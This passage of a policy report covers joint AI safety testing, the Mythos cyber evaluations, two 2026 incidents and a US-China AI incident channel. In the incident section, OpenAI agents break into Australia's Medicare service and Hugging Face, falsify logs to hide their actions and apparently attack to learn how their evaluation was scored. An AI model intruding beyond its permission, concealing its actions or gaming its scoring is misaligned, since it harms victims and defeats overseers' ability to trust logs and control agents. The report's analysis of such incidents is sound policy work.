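| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, the teams shared their code and logs and traced the disagreement to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much room the model had to reason. Correcting this cut the error rate in Singapore's results from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent. The first figure had overstated the model's error rate by a factor of more than two and a half.

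On the reading test, the scores varied for a different reason. The American team spent longer refining its instructions and let the model reason step by step, and the model scored more than 9 points higher for that team than for the British team.

These differences are harmless in tests of school mathematics. But in tests for dangerous skills, most such errors make the model look safer than it is, so less skilled testers are likely to write more reassuring reports. A model rarely completes an attack by accident, but it often fails one because of clumsy instructions or faulty software.

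Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network published in February 2025. It tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore put about 700 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from French to Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Another model graded the answers, and then each institute had people judge those in the languages it knew. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether a different computing setup would change the results.

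Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human judges disagreed with the automated grader more than the overall scores had suggested, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain ran more than 130,000 test samples on Mistral Large, most of them from a question set that France had built, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Because the members had agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model, they spent less time reconciling results than in the first exercise.

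The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest of the three and moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France contributed others, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English judgments. Of the two agents tested, the better one behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the other in about 23 per cent. Small differences between languages are unreliable because each language had only 156 tasks, each run once.

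The cyber part needed more computing and engineering, and only Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran it. They tested two open models on two public sets of hacking exercises. Each institute first ran a common baseline, then varied a different setting. Each model had a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. One model reached the limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder set, but it solved almost nothing more when the testers doubled the limit. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the failed tasks, so the scores may be somewhat too low.

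Two accounts of this exercise disagree about which model became less accurate when its output was made more random. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F, while Seah and colleagues name Model E. Presumably someone swapped the labels, and a government that relied on the summary alone would adjust the wrong model.

Members have since continued joint testing in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine use, with no attacker involved. In 2026 the whole network completed its first guidance on good practice, about a year after the third exercise. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown almost sixfold over that year. The guidance's general advice about keeping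 logs and stating a test's purpose will last, but its advice about particular settings may not.

### What early access revealed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking skills. UK AISI tested it and published the results the following week in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In those tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

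The more important test was a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that the newer version completed the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete that one.

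With only ten attempts, a result of 3 successes is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. If the two versions had been equally good, a rise from 3 to 6 or a larger one would still have occurred about 18 times in 100. The evidence that the newer version improved therefore comes as much from the second simulation as from that rise. Even the lower rate should worry a defender, because an attacker with a 30 per cent chance per attempt has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, if nobody notices the failures.

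The test's main limitation is that it does not show whether anyone would notice the attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, setting off alarms did not count against the model, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but the institute could not say the same of well-defended ones.

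A less well-equipped institute would probably have missed much of this. The British testers allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the budget in the third joint exercise, and the model was still improving near that limit. Testers who had concluded from the joint exercise that 2.5 million tokens were enough would have stopped much too early, though the members had warned that the finding might not hold for stronger models. Mythos Preview also solved the six longest of the institute's short exercises every time, even with 2.5 million tokens, so those exercises were no longer hard enough to show how far its ability went. Only a long simulation could show that, and the institute had been building harder tests since 2023.

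Testers also needed access to the right version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some early benchmark results came from an internal version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. People who disagreed about the model were sometimes discussing different versions. If an institute tests a model only once, before release, its results can be out of date within weeks without the institute knowing.

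### When other governments found out

*Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, reported that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April. A company official told Axios that Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). A briefing gives a government the developer's own account, which the government may have no means to check.

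Most other governments apparently learned of the danger when the public did. Germany's cybersecurity agency had no access to the model, though its president met Anthropic staff in San Francisco. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times that month without agreeing on how to share the model. The European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences.

The network's members therefore had a warning within days and independent confirmation from Britain a week later, but most of them waited months to use the model themselves. On 28 May, Commission officials were due in San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access. The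 next day, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including operators of power and water systems, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026).

On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The Commerce Department first allowed only selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, then lifted the ban on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost its promised access within days of the offer. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the April announcement. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

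UK AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, so five months is a long time. If open models had followed Mythos Preview with that lag, one with similar skills would have been released between August and November, and anyone could have downloaded it. Open models may have needed longer to match so large a jump, but defenders could not count on that.

### Which jobs one member can do for all

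Testing a model for a dangerous skill is close to a best-shot task, where the best single effort serves everyone, so Kenya loses little by not having its own simulated company network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the French institute's advice on limited resources, which is to start with the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. The published British results are enough for a small government deciding whether to warn its banks and power companies.

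They may not be enough for a government that wants to check the finding. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as cyber test data, which could help attackers or leak into a model's training data. This is sensible, but it gives smaller members the finding with only part of the evidence, as happened to the governments that heard Washington's claim about a Chinese nuclear test.

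Checking requires at least a second capable tester. In the 2024 trial, no team would have found the fault in the mathematics scores from its own results alone. The American and British institutes could check each other's results that autumn, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes. They did the same for an OpenAI model that December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Two or three strong institutes with simultaneous access would catch most errors of this kind, and expanding the group to ten would add little.

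Language testing reverses the usual order of strength among institutes. In the third exercise, one agent answered in Telugu only about half the time when the task was in Telugu. The automated judges' verdicts differed from human verdicts most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A large institute with plenty of computing power but no Kiswahili speakers would accept the automated verdicts without checking them, so Kenya is the stronger member for testing in Kiswahili.

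Securing national systems is the hardest job for a government to delegate. A ministry in another country can learn from a British report that weakly defended networks are in danger, but someone in that ministry still has to install the updates, replace old equipment and watch for intruders. Protecting a power grid or payment system that connects several countries is a weakest-link task, because an attacker can look for the worst-protected part.

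Countries without access to a model can still benefit from its use in defence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to more than 40 organizations whose technology underlies critical infrastructure, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. When one of them repairs a flaw in a widely used product, customers in any country benefit if they install the update. But nobody abroad will repair software that a government wrote for its own tax office or hospitals. To protect that software, its defenders need the model itself, or something nearly as good, before attackers have it. The gap in access is therefore more dangerous for defence than for testing.

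### Specialization and dependence

There is a good case for leaving the hardest tests to a few institutes. Expert testers are scarce, long simulations are expensive to build and run, and each additional user increases the risk that a dangerous model will leak. Two weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorized people had used a version of it. The company also said that the organizations asking for access differed in their ability to test such a model safely. That is probably true, although it is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to choose its testers.

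The drawback is that every other member depends on decisions it cannot influence. A warning reaches a small member only if the developer grants access, the US government does not object, and the testing institute publishes its findings. If each of the three agrees four times out of five, independently of the others, the warning gets through only about half the time. In practice, the first two decisions are linked. Quartz (2026) cites reports that Anthropic treated US clearance as a precondition for giving foreign governments access, and that the US government had blocked at least some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to widen the programme.

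Even the best-equipped member has no guarantee of access to a model before its release. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, though it had given access to comparable American organizations. TNW, which relayed the report, had not verified it. If the report is correct, UK AISI could not use its staff, simulations and three years of experience to test the model before release, and other governments lost the independent check they had in April.

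Observers disagreed about what the decision meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British government spokesperson pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before. Although one withheld model is thin evidence for a new policy, it is good evidence that access can end without notice, which matters more to anyone planning to depend on that access.

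Gaps in skill usually change over years, which gives other members time to notice, but a gap in access can open suddenly. Smaller members could reduce the danger by keeping enough staff to repeat tests on open models and judge other institutes' reports. They could also ask for an agreed share of early access for a second institute outside the United States. They could then rely on that institute if Britain's were shut out again, though the US government could block both at once.

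### How firmly the members are committed

There were already doubts about commitment a week after the network's launch, when Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether Britain's apparent reluctance to make testing compulsory and the American institute's uncertain future would hamper cooperation.

The American role in the joint exercises has since shrunk. The United States helped lead the first and contributed analysis to the second, but it did not take part in the third, and the published reports give no reason. It remains a member, however, and the third exercise used hacking tests and agents that the American institute had adapted. The United States has also continued to promote testing at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general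 release. The ban on foreign access followed ten days later. American policy seems to favour testing by Americans, and its position on testing by allies changed several times in one month.

Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. However, a model that can take over company networks is a weapon of sorts, and a government may reasonably want to know who can use it. The June ban was a crude way to do this, because it also shut out foreign staff at American companies and defenders in allied countries.

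Britain's commitment to the network looks firmer, as Britain coordinates the work and has taken part in every exercise. But it still relies on companies to volunteer their models. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the September report that such an institute "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. If Britain alone had required testing, that might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, since a developer can keep a model out of the country.

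The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal right to access models for testing. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treated the June cut-off as a lesson in dependence and urged European states to prioritise mastering such dependencies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. Before then, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would use them to obtain Mythos if necessary. ENISA's access the following month is weak evidence that the threat worked, because Anthropic had already offered that access in June and the powers belong to the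 AI Office, not ENISA.

The law applies to models that a company places on the European market. It is therefore weakest for a model like Mythos Preview, which the developer withholds from general sale and can offer only to American partners. If the US government forbids what the EU demands, an American company would probably obey its own government. When there is no such conflict, the EU's powers could still matter a good deal, because a developer that wants to sell its ordinary models in 27 countries has reason to stay on good terms with the office that supervises them.

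## Incident warnings between governments in 2026

The EU's powers cover models that a company puts on the market, but a model can cause trouble while its developer is still training or testing it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models entered other organizations' computer systems during internal exercises. An affected government needs to know quickly that such an intrusion was an accident, especially if the agents came from a rival country.

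### Two intrusions

In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA relayed.

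| | Australian Medicare service | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered the system | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Victim or its government knew | 10 September | By 16 July |
| Developer knew its agents were responsible | By 10 September | 20 July |
| Lag from first entry | 84 days until the government heard | 9 days until OpenAI identified its agents |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it.

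OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents, whereas the 84 days in the Australian case include both the time it took to discover the intrusion and any time it then took to tell the government. Developers need better monitoring of their agents if most of that delay came before the discovery, but a legal duty to report would help more if most of it came afterwards.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Even then, the purpose of the attack was hard to guess. METR, which evaluates frontier models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. A government that found several hundred coordinated agents covering their tracks in a hospital network would probably suspect a hostile state first.

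### What Washington and Beijing announced

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
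|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name, but Beijing kept the usual term in its text. The difference probably matters little, although a government reluctant to report an accident could argue that the agent involved fell well short of superintelligence.

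More seriously, neither government defined an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House left that threshold out of its announcement. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes found on 17 November that public statements still did not answer either question or explain what a government should do after receiving an alert.

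Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor events, but a high one would let a government stay silent until serious harm had occurred.

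The two governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of, whichever threshold they choose. Triolo said each would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A single contact point in a trade ministry would be poorly placed to alert them.

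The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest official account in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list the last two subjects, so Bessent may have been describing American hopes.

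### The November exchange

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted talks held during trade negotiations in the United States in September as the first AI dialogue. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led it and that the next one would take place on 27 November, a date no other outlet appears to have given. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. It proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

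Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

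If the leaders' conversation counts as the promised exchange, the governments kept to their timetable. It is unclear whether the separate meeting on 27 November took place. Officials sometimes hold such meetings without announcing them, so the lack of a public account is only weak evidence that they cancelled it.

### Tempo

A warning reaches a foreign government only after several steps:

$$T_{\text{warning}} = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{send}}$$

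The developer notices that its agent has entered an outside system and reports this to its government. That government decides to notify the other side and sends the message. A hotline speeds up only the sending, which is usually already the fastest step.

Suppose American agents accidentally enter a Chinese power company's network. The company spots them the same day, and officials in Beijing have three days to decide whether to treat the intrusion as an attack. If the developer takes nine days to identify its agents, as OpenAI did, and one more to tell Washington, which then takes two days to decide whether to warn Beijing, the warning arrives on day 12, nine days late. A perfect telephone line would save only a few hours. With a lag like the Australian one, the warning would be 81 days late.

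The developer in this example would have to trace its agents within about a day to meet the three-day deadline. Officials would also need authority to send an alert without waiting for a political decision. An agreed list of triggers would speed this up, because a duty officer can check an event against a list much faster than a cabinet can debate it. The lack of a definition of an incident therefore causes delay as well as confusion.

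Even a fast warning may come too late to prevent harm. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI identified the agents. A late warning can still stop the same agents from attacking again, help other possible victims look for intrusions, and keep a government from retaliating by mistake. Preventing mistaken retaliation matters most between nuclear powers, and a warning can do this after the intrusion if it arrives before the government responds.

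When a warning is late, defenders also learn about agents that developers have already surpassed. With a doubling time of 4 months, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows by about 60 per cent in 84 days.

The two governments could also use the channel to ask questions. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington on 16 July whether an American laboratory was running agents against the company. OpenAI might then have searched its records up to four days sooner. But OpenAI might equally have told Washington that nothing was wrong, and Washington might have repeated this to Beijing in good faith. Four days later that answer would have looked like a lie. It would be safer for a government to reply that it has found no link so far and is still looking.

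### When one side cannot detect or attribute

The value of a warning depends on what the recipient could have found out alone.

| What the victim can do | What a warning adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detect nor attribute the intrusion | News that it happened | The victim cannot tell which incidents the sender left out |
| Detect it but not attribute it | The identity of the developer | A sincere denial may be wrong |
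| Detect and attribute it | A claim that it was an accident | The victim has to judge whether to believe the claim |

A country with weak sensors gains the most from each warning and is the least able to check whether any are missing. It therefore depends on the sender's honesty, just as small members of the network of AI safety institutes depend on published British test results. This dependence is more worrying between rivals because the sender can choose to report only harmless accidents.

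In the case in the third row, the government being warned may not believe the warning, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also claim that its AI agents had escaped. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, raised the case of agents entering sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. The Straits Times quotes his point that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

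An early warning is more believable because an attacker who reports an undiscovered intrusion gives up its access. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It also thinks Washington would report an accident before China discovered it 60 per cent of the time, but would do so for a real attack only 5 per cent of the time. If Washington warns early, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident should rise from 50 to about 92 per cent. If China finds the agents first, the estimate should fall to about 30 per cent.

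A warning channel can make an honest government look guilty if that government fails to warn in time. The danger is smaller if the other side knows how slow developers are to report accidents. If Beijing expects an early warning in only 10 per cent of accidents, silence lowers its estimate of the chance that an incident was accidental from 50 to about 49 per cent. Governments that open a channel before their companies can monitor their own agents would do well to tell each other how long those companies usually take to report an accident.

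Logs would be the obvious evidence that an intrusion was an accident. In the Hugging Face case the agents tried to falsify them, so a suspicious government could reasonably doubt even logs that a developer handed over in good faith. An AI system that conceals its actions is therefore a greater threat to a warning channel than one that only breaks in. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping logs on systems that their agents cannot alter.

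Attribution is even harder when an agent runs on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see what downloaded copies do. Beijing might learn that an agent in an American network used a Chinese model without knowing who was running it. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. That works for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but much less well for one that thousands of people have copied.

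Neither summer intrusion would have tested the US-China channel. One hit an American company and the other hit the Australian government, which is outside the arrangement. Australia is a close American ally with capable security services, and it still waited 84 days for a warning. A smaller country with no special relationship with Washington or Beijing might wait longer, and it has no agreed channel to either.

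### Why the leader and the follower want different warnings

The country with the more capable agents will probably cause more serious accidents abroad, so the United States might send more warnings than it receives. China would learn something from each warning about what American models can do, perhaps before their release, and would gain time to repair its systems. The United States would benefit mainly because China would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. This benefit is large if the alternative is retaliation, but easy to neglect until an accident happens.

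Confidence in a lead can make talks easier. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions on AI. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Both can be right, because the leading country risks little by talking but might lose its lead by accepting serious monitoring.

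Warnings about new training runs show the conflict more clearly than warnings about accidents. Both states will want them only if neither expects a small lead to last. War on the Rocks adds that both must expect development to continue, and that the possible harm from an emergency race to catch up must outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

A simple calculation shows why the leader may refuse an agreement under which both sides give warning. Suppose a lasting monopoly is worth 100, and a secret training run that causes an emergency race leaves its owner 10 worse off. A leader that gives its secret run a 20 per cent chance of producing a monopoly expects to gain 20, more than the loss. A follower with a 2 per cent chance expects to gain only 2, so it prefers the agreement. If the leader lowers its own estimate to 5 per cent, it prefers the agreement too. The two states could therefore disagree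 about warnings even if they agree on every technical fact, because one has a better chance of gaining a monopoly.

Officials also measure the US lead over China in different ways. TechRadar quoted Bessent as saying of China's effort to build its own chips that "they are probably many years behind". In tests, Chinese models trail American ones by about 8 months. Someone who looks at the chip gap may think the United States can safely be open, or that it can win outright, but they would be less confident of either if they looked at the model gap.

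### Declared training runs

The War on the Rocks article proposes a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it could ask for access to a site under agreed restrictions. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. They would also need help from other countries that host relevant chips, because a developer could otherwise run its training there.

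Timing would be easier to manage under this arrangement than in an incident channel. A large training run can take weeks or months, and the declaration comes before it starts, so a warning of this kind could still be useful after a delay that would make an incident alert useless.

The harder problem is what else the monitors learn as they check. The article draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and plainly weapons sites, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and monitors have to look closely to tell which. AI data centres fall in between. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot one day and an intelligence agency the next.

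Better analysis makes monitoring more effective, but it also makes each record more revealing. A series of short compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of failure may show how reliable a country's computing supply is. An analyst can combine both with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored records once it has better tools. If the inspected state fears this enough, it will allow less access, and the verifier may know less than before.

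Suppose a state will tolerate losing 50 units of secret information. At first, each record gives the verifier 1 unit of evidence about compliance and 0.5 units of secrets, so the state can hand over 100 records, which provide 100 units of evidence. Better AI tools then let the verifier extract 1.2 units of evidence from each record, but also 1.5 units of secrets. The state now hands over only 33 records, which provide about 40 units of evidence, so the verifier learns less than half as much about compliance as it did with the weaker tools.

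The outcome depends on how much evidence each record contains relative to secrets. New tools that improved this ratio would benefit both sides. The article therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that a monitor can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. It treats the idea that this could work against a determined state as conjecture. Domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which the other side has more reason to refuse.

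Incident reports have the same problem on a smaller scale. A bare notice of an accident gives away little, but it is also weak evidence. A full technical account would be more convincing but might reveal how the agent got in and what an unreleased model can do. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

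### A joint proposal for verification

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international dialogue on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve researchers from China and the West. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation about what the two countries can and cannot hope to verify together, then examines how to turn a broad goal into a specific claim that someone can check. For instance, "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "we stored no copy of this model outside these two buildings" is at least the right kind of claim.

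Shih and colleagues discuss three ways of checking such claims, which they regard as complementary:

- oversight-based verification, which, as the name suggests, relies on people and institutions that examine what a developer does;
- proof-based verification, in which technical evidence supports a claim, ideally without exposing the underlying secrets;
- infrastructure-based verification, which looks to the chips and data centres that AI needs.

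A combination of methods can be much stronger than any one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, together they would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. In practice some would fail together, since a state that hides an entire data centre escapes every method that starts from a list of declared sites.

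The paper by Shih and colleagues also considers how the two countries could advance research on verification that both trust. Neither government is likely to put a rival's monitoring device in its data centres, or to believe readings from a device that the rival built alone. The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts had years to overcome a similar difficulty over nuclear tests. AI researchers may have less time, and their equipment would sit much closer to commercial and military secrets.

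Shih and colleagues are cautious about what the two countries could use today. They say that some of the mechanisms are less mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will require further research, testing and talks with officials and companies. They present the paper as preparation for more capable systems that may call for more ambitious measures. The mechanisms would not speed up a warning about an escaped agent in the near future, but better evidence of what a developer's systems did would make such a warning easier to believe.

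### Surviving a political crisis

Washington and Beijing have shown different degrees of enthusiasm for their AI dialogue from the start. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced it as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit there, while Washington had not issued a matching statement when the paper was written. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that even the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel rests on parallel announcements, so either government could abandon it without withdrawing from a treaty.

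Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who supported talks with China but warned that they must not drift towards global governance. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations would allow. A channel for accidents fits within these limits, but the verification that Shih and colleagues discuss might not.

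The AI dialogue is vulnerable because it is part of the trade negotiations. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Bessent's department had helped draft the restrictions. Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, therefore shares responsibility for the dispute most likely to disrupt it. The trade truce faces a deadline in January 2027. If it collapses, the officials who would normally discuss AI incidents may stop meeting for reasons unrelated to AI.

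The arrangement currently depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor may not feel committed to the arrangement.

The two countries also have military channels. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A working group on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month. A proposed memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it. Officers could use these contacts to pass on an AI warning if the new channel failed, though they might lack the technical knowledge to explain it.

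But military channels have failed in past crises. China cancelled several in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. These included the maritime talks, which were held again in Shanghai in 2026. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Because Beijing has treated communication partly as something to withdraw in protest, these channels are least dependable when the risk of misreading an accident is greatest.

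An AI channel might last longer if its work were routine and technical. Triolo suggested that staff could run it through existing AI safety institutions, and he thought its durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Staff could exchange test messages and minor reports in quiet periods, so that each side would learn how quickly the other normally answers. Their governments could still order them to stop, but would have less reason to if the channel offered no platform for a political statement and both sides had already used it to clear up a false alarm.

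## AI 2040: Plan A and the chips that stay hidden

The incident channel leaves Washington and Beijing free to develop AI as fast as they can. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the two governments regulate development together. The group's scenario, *AI 2040*, follows this policy, called Plan A, from a US-Chinese deal in 2029 to the arrival of superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) in 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

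The deal has to work between two states that each expect the other to cheat. Much therefore depends on how many chips a state could hide from inspectors, and how far it could advance its AI with them.

### How the deal would work

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the arrangement. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate all the existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to organizations building the monitoring technology, so he knows the plan well but is not a neutral judge of it.

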